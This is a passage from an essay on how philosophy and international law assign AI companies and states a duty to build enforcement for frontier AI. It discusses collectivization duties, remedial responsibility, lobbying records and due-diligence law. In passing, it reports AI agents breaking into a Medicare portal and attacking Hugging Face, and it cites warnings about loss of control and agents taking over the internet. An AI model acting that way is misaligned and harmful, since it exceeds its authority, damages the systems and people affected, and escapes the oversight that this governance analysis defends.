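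4. **Accept its assignment.** The board asks one person to house two victims and another to bake ten loaves. Members may also have to encourage others to do their jobs, or even do the jobs for them.

To fulfil the duty, each person must help set up the body and also do what they can to have a reasonable belief that it will help the victims on their behalf. By this standard, a state that joined an inspection agency knowing the agency would never inspect anyone would not have done its duty.

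If two companies, A and B, each signal willingness by promising "I will if you will", both can keep their promises by doing nothing. Schwenkenbecher adopts a solution from Robert Goodin, in which each party also promises "I will, if you will if I will". B's first promise, to act if A does, meets the condition in A's second promise, so A must act. B's first promise then requires B to act too. Schwenkenbecher thinks that a party that offers less fails in its duty to make joint action possible. She also thinks that an agent who could persuade reluctant partners must try, within reasonable limits.

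Wringe complains that Collins treats collectivization duties as a brute moral fact. This seems unfair given Collins's later paper, which justifies each person's duty by the good of helping the victims. Schwenkenbecher raises a more serious difficulty about control. The founders of a group agent can't guarantee what it will do, because its decisions may differ from what any of them wanted. So they can have a duty to create the group with the aim of solving the problem, but the duty to solve it belongs to the group.

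On this view, if all the founders do their best and their negotiations still fail, nobody has violated a duty to create enforcement, because they only had duties to try. This is hard to accept when the result is a preventable disaster, but it follows from the principle that "ought implies can".

Elizabeth Cripps, in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), distinguishes three kinds of duty an agent can have when no fair collective scheme exists: mimicking duties to do what such a scheme would require, promotional duties to bring one about, and direct duties to reduce the harm or help its victims. She puts promotional duties ahead of mimicking ones. On her view, a developer that obeyed the rules of an imagined AI treaty but never supported a real one would have its priorities wrong.

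### Cooperation between bodies that already exist

In *Cooperative duties of efficiency and efficacy*, De Haan (2022) starts with group agents that are already working on a problem. Two fire brigades are each protecting a city from a wildfire, and a town between them is unprotected. Neither can spare enough people to save the town alone, but they could protect all three places if they pooled some of their firefighters and trucks. De Haan thinks they ought to. If wildfires keep coming back and improvised cooperation is too unreliable, they may have to form a permanent body.

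More generally, group agents have a *pro tanto* duty to cooperate when this would protect more people's rights or protect them with less burden, and when some partnership has a good enough chance of success to justify the burdens involved. De Haan follows Collins in letting the required chance vary with the stakes. Trying to deflect a giant asteroid would be worthwhile even at poor odds. But the chance needs to be higher if a failed attempt would do damage, or if the agents would have to give up useful work already under way.

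Group agents that cannot solve a whole problem should look for a part they can solve, such as one region or one cause. Two governments could start by agreeing to report AI incidents to each other, even if they had no hope of agreeing on limits for training. They would not have to merge to form a new body, since group agents can be members of one, as states are members of the United Nations.

De Haan thinks some group agents have a duty of justice to cooperate, and that others may enforce it. A police officer who sees four people attacking someone and can't stop them alone has to call for backup, because people rely on the police and so don't organise their own protection. An AI safety institute may be in a similar position if the public relies on it and it could test models properly only with help from institutes abroad.

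A company that does no safety work could still have a collectivization duty, even though it has no efforts to combine with anyone else's. De Haan does not claim that cooperative duties are the only ones, and it would be odd if doing no safety work exempted the company from duty.

### The objections from allocation and disagreement

In their chapter, De Haan and Schwenkenbecher criticise what they call the Simple View, that citizens have a collective duty to create just institutions and that each must do their part. They discuss citizens of a single state, but their objections apply at least as strongly to a duty held by humanity as a whole.

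One objection is that people can't know what "their part" is without some way of allocating contributions. This is easy in a referendum, where each citizen only has to vote, but if the government ignores the result, it is unclear whether the voters have done their part or must do more. Some burdens can be divided centrally. For example, a German government advisory council proposed giving each country a share of a global budget for greenhouse gas emissions. The work of founding an inspection agency can't be divided as neatly because, unlike emissions, it can't be measured in tonnes.

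The chapter also considers a bottom-up approach, in which agents ask themselves four questions from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young: how much power they have over the unjust arrangement, how much they benefit from it, what interest they have in changing it, and whether they can draw on existing groups to do so. The answers show that a minister has to do more than a pensioner, though they do not produce exact shares of the duty.

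Collectivization duties, which are duties to help form a body that can act, partly avoid the problem of allocating tasks. Nearly anyone can signal willingness with little effort, and one purpose of the new body is to allocate the harder tasks. Someone still has to decide who will call the first meeting and pay for it. Schwenkenbecher thinks the agents best able to start joint action have the strongest duty to do so.

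A deeper problem is that reasonable people can disagree about whether existing institutions are unjust, what should replace them, and how to make the change. If each person ought to promote the institution they reasonably think best, some will have a duty to build what others have a duty to prevent. If we say instead that everyone ought to promote the same institution, we deny that the disagreement was reasonable. Schwenkenbecher's account of joint duties is especially vulnerable to this problem, because when conscientious agents disagree about which option is best, her first condition fails and there is no joint duty.

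De Haan and Schwenkenbecher consider two ways to avoid the conflict. The first is to limit the duty to basic institutions that no reasonable person opposes, but people who agree that an institution should exist can still disagree about its design. The second is to replace the duty to create just institutions with a duty to protest against unjust ones. This would avoid the conflict, but it would leave no duty to create institutions.

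Held's example of the collapsed building suggests a better reply. The rescuers needed a way to choose between plans because they disagreed about them, much as Kant and Kavka thought that honest disagreement makes government necessary. So reasonable disagreement may rule out a duty to build one particular enforcer without ruling out a duty to set up a procedure for choosing one. The parties may also disagree about the procedure, such as whether every country should have an equal vote, but people often accept a procedure they don't think is best because having none would be worse.

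### Frontier AI as a test

Most of these theories were developed with climate change and poverty in mind, problems to which millions of people each contribute very little. Frontier AI is different because a few companies and states control most of what matters. OpenAI, Anthropic, the United States and China all meet Erskine's criteria, and their leaders can talk to one another directly.

This greatly weakens the objection that an unorganised group cannot act. The main parties have no common decision procedure, but they are much more like the five passers-by than like humanity, so they could plausibly have a joint duty if they agreed on what to do. This also removes the worry that no single contribution makes a difference, because a decision by the United States to negotiate would change a great deal, whereas one more person at a rally probably changes nothing.

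One refusal also does more damage in a small group than among millions of people. On Schwenkenbecher's account, an agent's duty to contribute ends once it has good reason to believe that a party whose help is necessary won't take part. A worldwide system of AI enforcement would need both the United States and China, so if either firmly refused, the others would no longer have a duty to build that system. They might still have a duty to build the next best thing, just as a bystander who can't stop an attack alone should at least call the police.

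The parties can easily signal willingness. OpenAI's stated support for compulsory disclosure was something like the first of Collins and Lawford-Smith's steps. To satisfy Goodin's formula, OpenAI would also have to say which other companies must accept the rule and what it would do once they had.

De Haan cites Collins's argument that a duty can't be too demanding for a group agent itself. A company has no life of its own to sacrifice, so it can object only that it is unable to comply or that compliance would burden other people too much, such as employees who would lose their jobs. This makes Rawls's excuse of excessive cost harder for a company to use than for a person.

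A few organised parties can bargain over who does what, which makes the allocation problem smaller but doesn't solve it. None of the three answers settles how much of the duty falls on OpenAI compared with Anthropic, or on either company compared with the American government. That depends on particular facts, such as who created the risk.

Disagreement remains the hardest objection, but not every disagreement is reasonable. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher take their sense of "reasonable" from Rawls, for whom reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms and to keep them if others do. A company that rejects every proposal that would bind it, and never offers one of its own, does not meet that standard. Its disagreement may still block an agreement, but it doesn't excuse the company from the duty to seek one.

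Enforcement for AI would also affect people who have no power to create it. Five companies and two governments might agree on rules that suited them and left everyone else exposed. Wringe's view has an advantage here because it gives everyone a part in the duty, including people outside the negotiations, who can still press their own governments. New developers raise a similar difficulty. Schwenkenbecher points out that only existing agents can have duties, so a company founded next year has no duty today to help build the system. The present parties would have to design a system that could bind that company once it exists.

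## Special duties of developers

If a few companies and governments share a duty to create enforcement for AI, they need a way to divide it. Equal shares would be odd, since some create the danger and others mostly face it. Philosophers have studied the same problem in famine, poverty and bad working conditions, where many agents could help and each has some reason to think another should go first.

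### Criteria for dividing a shared duty

David Miller opens *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) with the children of Iraq, many of whom lacked food and medicine while the country was under United Nations sanctions. One could argue that the duty to help them belonged to the states behind the sanctions, to Saddam Hussein's government, or to Iraqis in general. Miller uses the term "remedial responsibility" for a special duty to put a bad situation right. An agent can have this duty without being to blame.

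Miller thinks agents acquire this responsibility through some connection with the people in trouble. Collins (2016) lists six such connections in *Distributing States' Duties*: an agent may have helped cause the situation, have brought it about through its own choices (even without fault), be to blame for it, be especially able to remedy it, benefit from it, or belong to the same community as the victims. She thinks each connection gives an agent moral reasons to act.

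Developers' duties come mainly from causing a risk, benefiting from it, and being able to reduce it. Knowledge is part of ability, but it deserves separate treatment because developers know much more about their models than anyone else does. A promise can also create a duty, even for an agent with no earlier connection to the people at risk.

Robert Goodin, by contrast, argues in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that many special duties are a way of assigning general duties, which everyone has, to particular people. For example, a hospital cares for its patients better by giving each one a particular doctor than by having every doctor spend a few minutes with every patient. Each doctor has a special duty to her own patients because this arrangement works. If she can't care for them all, the hospital should give some of them to someone else.

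In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2006) looks at people who contribute to an injustice only by taking part in a larger social process. Her main example is the clothing industry. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt takes part in a system that makes mistreating workers profitable, even though the shopper hasn't mistreated the person who sewed it. Young accepts that courts should hold an abusive factory owner liable, but argues that everyone in the system also shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. People with more power or privilege have more of this responsibility.

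Erck, in *Taking responsibility responsibly*, asks whether this kind of responsibility requires people only to do something, no matter what. This is a bigger problem for the shopper, who can't easily tell which action would help, than for a company that employs lobbyists and safety researchers.

### When the criteria point to different companies

Suppose a company with twenty employees publishes an AI model that anyone can download, and criminals use it to break into hospitals. The company can't recall the copies and has no money to repair the damage. A much larger competitor had no part in causing the problem, but it has a model that can find and fix the flaws in the hospitals' software.

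Miller would compare the strength of each connection, without a fixed ranking. Dzah, in a thesis on Miller's later book, describes him as weighing the factors equally, which presumably means that none automatically comes first. Miller also distinguishes immediate from final responsibility. The large company could then have to fix the software now, because patients are in danger, while the small one has to pay for the fix afterwards.

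Brooks objects in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that, on Miller's theory, those who caused the suffering may end up with no responsibility to remedy it. That could easily happen here if the small company goes bankrupt. Brooks, who was writing about states, also points out that no international mechanism makes the responsible states help. So even a perfect division of the duty would not ensure that each party does its share.

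On Goodin's view, the best arrangement is the one that best protects the hospitals, so the large company should act unless someone else already has that job. If the law has given the job to a national cyber security agency, the agency should act first. The small company's fault still matters, because making careless companies pay gives others a reason to be careful.

Young would ask why anyone can publish such a model without a check, and why hospitals depend on software with so many flaws. The two companies, the hospitals and the legislature would share responsibility for changing this, and the large company would have more of it than the small one because it has more power. Young would leave the question of who pays for this week's repairs to liability law.

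The conflict between cause and ability is weaker when the task is to build an enforcement system, which takes expertise, money and political influence. The large company has more of all three. Its innocence in the hospital case also matters little, since it probably creates similar risks with its own models.

### What the criteria ask of frontier developers

Frontier developers create the risks that enforcement is supposed to control. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish between deciding about a risk, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. People exposed to a risk without a say in it are open to domination by those who decide, and the deciders are ethically responsible to them for imposing it. OpenAI decided how to test the agent that got into the Medicare portal, and Australians had no say. More careful testing would have made a break-in less likely, but OpenAI would still have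 decided alone how much risk Australians should face. A binding rule takes part of that decision away from the company, so a developer's safe conduct can't replace its support for binding rules.

Developers benefit from selling their models and from the lack of an enforcer, which spares them delays, inspections and fines. The second benefit gives them a more specific reason to pay for oversight, and they can afford it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. But a company that pays for its own inspection can gain influence over the inspector. A compulsory levy would avoid this if the legislature sets the amount and the regulator decides how to spend it, whereas a donation would not, because the company can withdraw it.

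In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether technologists or states have the duty to provide this benefit. Their claim is about benefits, not safety, but if it is right, it looks less like charity when a developer spends some of its profits on protecting people abroad.

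A developer can reduce risk mostly through its own conduct. It can stop a training run today, while a regulator might need months and a court order. For the second-order duty, its influence over legislation matters more. It can't pass laws, but its executives can meet with legislators and argue for rules that bind the company.

A developer should be free to lobby against such rules only if it does so openly and offers an alternative that would protect people at least as well. A company that finds a fatal flaw in every bill does not meet this condition. A ban on all opposition would seem easier still to comply with, since it requires only silence, but it would be foolish and less fair. A developer may honestly think that a bill is badly written, and it may be the only party able to see why.

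The strongest argument for disclosure rests on what developers know. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. The forceps could have saved many women and children who died. Other people's safety may likewise depend on what AI companies know about dangers, and outsiders often don't know that this knowledge exists. Services Australia couldn't have asked OpenAI about a break-in that the agency had not noticed. Developers should therefore answer questions truthfully and also volunteer what regulators need to know, including near misses and embarrassing test results. If details would help an attacker, developers can give them to regulators in confidence.

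Promises can make these vague duties definite. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Each company now owes that access even if no other criterion requires it. But a company chooses what to promise and can withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Duties that rest only on promises are therefore a poor basis for a lasting system.

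### Whether the leading developer owes more

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes his company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Other companies then usually become more interested in that practice. Amodei admits to a tension in this strategy, because being ahead gives a company the most influence but also speeds up the whole field.

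The leading developer might have extra responsibility for several reasons. It contributes more to the speed of the race, since others are trying to catch up with it. It is likely to learn of new dangers first. It can also give up some time without falling behind, which a company in fifth place can't do.

However, it is often unclear who the leader is, and the lead can change within weeks. A leader that slows down a lot will soon lose the lead, and the extra burden will pass to a rival that may take it less seriously. A careless company in second place may also create more danger than the leader. The extra burden is therefore easiest to defend when it involves actions that let the leader keep the lead, such as sharing safety methods, reporting new dangers early, supporting rules that would bind everyone or, if the lead is long enough, accepting a short delay.

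None of this gives a company a duty to become the leader. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) takes this as a reason to doubt the strategy. He thinks Anthropic is pulling others into a race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) while setting them a safety standard that is still much too low.

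### Whether companies should help build public institutions

In *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?* (2009), the business ethicist Nien-hê Hsieh argues that multinational companies in countries that lack well-ordered institutions must do more than obey the law. He argues that they have a responsibility to promote such institutions, based on the duty not to cause harm. For example, a mine that would be safe under competent inspectors may poison a river where there are none, even if its managers do not want to hurt anyone. Companies cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it does not require them to be generous.

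Hsieh did not have AI in mind, but a frontier developer is in a similar position almost everywhere, because even countries with good courts and honest officials have few institutions that can control its models. A mining company can get out of this position by leaving a country that has no inspectors, but a developer whose agents use the internet may affect every country, so it would have to stop building such agents.

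Other agents may have to act before companies do. In *Ranking Agents of Justice*, Williams considers when a corporation should step in if the state fails to do its job. He thinks choosing whichever agent is most able to help is too simple. This seems right for legislation, since a rich company might draft a bill faster than a parliament but shouldn't take over the parliament's role.

One worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* notes that critics of Amodei's September proposals asked whether tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the framework Anthropic published in June would cover a developer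 of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These thresholds partly answer the worry, because a new competitor would be exempt for a long time.

Companies can also capture regulation by keeping the rules too weak, and exempting small companies doesn't prevent this. Common Dreams (2026) reports a version of this objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model could become. Approving models one at a time might therefore let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a good reason to distrust companies' proposals, but if companies stayed silent in public, they would still lobby in private, and legislators would lose information that only the companies have. In Lawfare, Kevin Frazier advises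 taking Amodei's views seriously but with some scepticism, because Amodei has so much at stake.

The other worry is democratic legitimacy. Nobody elected Amodei or Sam Altman, and their companies' spending on legislation gives them a much larger say than ordinary citizens have. Hsieh considers a related objection, that companies interfere without justification in a foreign country's affairs when they promote institutions there.

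The best reply to concerns about developers' political influence is that a developer can owe a legislature its records, testimony and public support for binding rules, while the legislature decides what those rules are. Staying out of politics wouldn't be more democratic, since without rules the company makes the decisions itself. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, proposes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that developers seek as broad and legitimate an authority for their decisions as circumstances allow. Supporting rules that others write is one way to do this. The reply is weaker for people abroad, since an Australian, for example, can't vote for the American Congress that would write the rules.

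### What the companies have said and done

OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for federal law eight days apart in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a large difference between them: OpenAI's evaluator cannot block a model, while Anthropic's system, modelled on aviation safety, lets the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported. It was not required to do so, but mandatory evaluation may not change much if it cannot stop a release.

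Both companies had already taken positions on state bills. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, who later apologised to the Australian inquiry, wrote to the sponsor of California's SB 1047 to oppose it. The bill would have required safety plans for the largest models, and Kwon argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder California bill on transparency. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei also opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. He wanted a federal transparency standard instead.

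Their political money has gone in different directions too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Brockman gave his own money, not the company's. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Lobbying totals don't show whether a company is asking for stronger or weaker rules.

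By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement for employees of frontier AI companies, according to a copy of the signatory list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026). Of these, 267 signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. Individual employees often know a lot about the risks but have little power over company policy, so a joint statement is a sensible way for them to do their part.

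Amodei used the same phrase in the title of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
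2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require its competitors to do the same. Mowshowitz says the companies have given evaluators some access, but not the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

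A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked in October. It would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would have to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent danger within 72 hours. But the department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

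Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the same figures in a draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June. In that draft, the figures define the catastrophic risks that companies have to plan for, while in Anthropic's they are a condition for stopping a model. Stopping a model would do the most good before it is released, when it is hard to prove that a disaster is imminent.

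The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports this alongside Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong law. Mowshowitz thought it did not, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan. He thought it improved on their bill by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information.

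Bullock also suggested a respectable reason to limit the government's powers, which is that a president might abuse them against a company he dislikes. Anthropic had grounds to worry about this, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable protection against abuse, but the risk of abuse doesn't explain why the danger has to be imminent.

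Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. He promised to revise the section on state laws.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the second part of his essay. It proposes that a law for frontier developers contain five elements:

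- risk assessments whenever a company begins to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release;
- mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with power for regulators to block training, internal use or release;
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company;
- a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors;
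- a ban on training or releasing models beyond certain levels of capability unless their safety has improved to match.

Amodei now wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he said that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. His proposal went well beyond the October draft, particularly on blocking models and on state law. He didn't propose specific values for the capability thresholds, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out. He also rejected a complete halt, such as the one in a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, arguing that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own statement proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

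Anthropic had already taken some steps. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had begun a 14-day waiting period of its own. The delay sets the company back in a close race, though smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of it. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that the shares rose about 9% that day, so investors don't seem to have minded. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking a promise.

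Bullock agreed with much of the new essay but said that people now had to judge Anthropic by its actions. He accused the company of promoting only one federal bill, the October draft, which contained almost none of the essay's sensible ideas. He argued that its whole lobbying record is consistent with wanting as little democratic oversight as possible. That goes too far, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and even the October draft would impose some duties. But his criticism of Anthropic's federal lobbying is harder to answer, because a company that wanted the rules in the November essay had little reason to offer Congress so much less six weeks earlier.

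Amodei wrote that he intends to make advocating for the five elements one of his top priorities. Bullock suggested testing whether he means it by having someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes and then having Anthropic say publicly whether it supports or opposes the bill.

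## Duties of states

Most accounts make states the first bearers of the duty to create enforcement, mainly because states have legal powers that companies lack. Anthropic can endorse a strong bill, for example, but only Congress can pass one. A state can pass laws that bind companies that never agreed to them. It can search offices, seize records and impose fines or prison sentences. It can also give its promises to other states legal force by making treaties. In *Agents of Justice* (2001), the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls agents with such powers primary agents of justice because they can decide what others have to do. Companies are usually secondary agents, which contribute mostly by meeting the demands that primary agents set.

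AI may be weakening states' hold on these powers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026 that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that only governments willing to legislate could rein in this concentration of power. If both are right, states have a reason to act while they still can, since no company could legislate in their place.

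International law already requires states to protect life, prevent serious harm to other states, and cooperate. These duties predate frontier AI, so it is not obvious how far they apply to it.

### The duty to protect life

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most states have joined, requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, the expert group that monitors the treaty, explained that states must also protect people from threats by private persons and companies. The duty applies once a threat is reasonably foreseeable, so a state can breach it before anyone dies.

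The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, described what the duty requires in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. An expert report had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The court held that Turkey had violated the right to life. It also held that a state must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, whether public or private, which implies that a safety law without supervision is not enough.

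Victims and their families can complain only to a body whose authority their state has accepted. The United States joined the covenant without accepting the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee, and China signed the covenant in 1998 but never ratified it. These two states host most frontier developers, and they are therefore the hardest to hold to this duty.

People abroad have even less recourse. The committee thinks states must regulate companies on their territory whose activities directly and foreseeably affect the right to life of people elsewhere. But the United States has long held that the covenant applies only inside its own borders. In 2024 the European Court rejected claims by six young Portuguese people against 32 foreign governments over greenhouse gas emissions, because harmful effects abroad did not bring the applicants under those governments' jurisdiction.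 If an American model endangered people in Barbados, they would have a much clearer legal claim against Barbados than against the United States. This difference is hard to defend morally, since on Shue's account a person's right to security doesn't depend on where the threat comes from.

### Due diligence toward other states

Due diligence is the care a state must take to keep activities under its control from seriously harming other states. In an early case, a smelter at Trail in British Columbia released sulphur dioxide that damaged farmland across the border in Washington State. The United States complained, and in 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible and set up a system to limit and measure the smelter's emissions. The tribunal expected Canada to control the smelter even though a private company owned it.

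A state has this duty when it knows, or ought to know, of a risk of significant harm. The duty concerns conduct, so an accident does not breach it if the state took proper care, and greater danger requires greater care. In 2010, ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill on a shared river, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence requires suitable rules and also "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". Where the duty applies, international law therefore already requires a state to have domestic enforcement.

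The injured state can complain, but Australia would have had a weak case over the Medicare break-in because the harm was slight and there is no sign that American authorities knew what the agent was doing. Now that several incidents are public, American authorities would find it harder to plead ignorance after the next break-in.

Whether the rule applies to software is disputed. The Trail and pulp mill cases concerned physical pollution, and Britain and Israel have both said that states' practice does not yet establish a binding due diligence rule for cyberspace. But in its first judgment on such a duty, in 1949, the International Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, which killed more than forty sailors. The court based this on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of others. That obligation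 is not limited to pollution, so it should also cover data centres on a state's territory.

### The duty to cooperate

States have a duty to cooperate when they share a danger that none of them can manage alone. In 2001 Ireland tried to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea let the plant open but ordered both governments to exchange information, monitor the risks and work together on measures to prevent pollution.

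The duty also requires states to negotiate in good faith. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that a state is not negotiating if it insists on its own position and won't consider any change to it. But a state that has honestly tried to reach an agreement can still refuse to sign one. A state whose neighbour won't consult it can complain, but bad faith is difficult to prove.

The duty to cooperate is the closest thing in law to a second-order duty to create enforcement between countries. Like Collins's collectivization duties, it requires states to take steps toward a common body, but not to succeed. It is best established for the environment and the sea. UN members promise in the Charter to cooperate on economic and social problems, but the promise is so general that a state could claim to comply by attending a conference.

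### Whether states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. In outline:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability but generally accept that it is above zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, states must not put off measures against potentially irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain.
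3. This principle is a general principle of international law, and it now covers any existential risk to humanity.
4. The right to life gives states positive duties to protect people.
5. So states must regulate AI to reduce this risk without waiting for scientific certainty.

The first step sets a low bar, because almost any new technology has some chance of causing a disaster. The argument needs evidence that the danger is plausible. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, but a survey of opinions is fairly weak evidence for a legal duty.

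In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes its co-chair Yoshua Bengio as saying that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control. But governments can no longer say that nobody warned them, which matters because both the duty to protect life and due diligence depend on what a state could foresee.

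The third step is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact contours of the principle. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in beef, the United States argued that precaution was only an "approach", and the appeal body of the World Trade Organization declined to decide whether it was a general principle of law. The best-known statement of the principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, concerns environmental damage. The reasoning behind it also applies to AI, because waiting for proof is a mistake when the proof might be an irreversible disaster. But extending the principle to AI in law would usually require states to accept the extension, and the most important host state rejects even the narrower version.

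Even if the principle binds all states, it doesn't specify what they must do. If Amodei is right that a complete halt could let authoritarian states get ahead, the halt might also do irreversible harm. A cautious government worried about both dangers could reasonably choose testing and limits over a ban.

### The 2025 opinion on climate change

The argument is stronger if it treats precaution as part of due diligence, so that precaution doesn't have to bind states by itself. The International Court of Justice took roughly this approach in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, which the UN General Assembly had requested at Vanuatu's urging. Advisory opinions are not binding, but in this one the court unanimously set out what it thinks the law already is.

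The court held that every state must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including states outside the climate treaties. Because the threat is so serious, the standard is "stringent". States have to act on the best available science, assess risks beforehand, and take precautions where the science is uncertain. The duty also depends on each state's means, so rich countries have to do more than poor ones.

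The court said that a company's emissions do not automatically count as the state's own conduct. But the state is responsible for failing to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit them.

The court called cooperation a duty under customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as binding. States can choose how to cooperate, but they cannot treat their efforts as purely voluntary and beyond scrutiny. The court also held that states owe the duty to prevent climate harm to all other states. A country that has suffered no damage can therefore demand that a violator stop, though it can't claim compensation for itself.

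The reasoning about private companies applies readily to AI, because it doesn't depend on carbon dioxide. Causation may even be easier to show for AI, since investigators could often trace an attack by an AI agent to one developer in one country, while billions of people contribute to warming.

Other parts of the court's reasoning apply less well to AI. The judges could rely on decades of climate reports that governments had approved line by line, while the UN's AI panel published its first report only in July 2026. They could also read the general duty alongside detailed climate treaties. The closest equivalent for AI is the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which Druzin and colleagues note doesn't specifically address the risk of extinction. The court was also discussing harm to the environment. That would probably cover a model that helped someone release a dangerous virus,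 but not one that shut down hospital computers. For the second case, a lawyer would have to rely on the older principle from the Albanian case.

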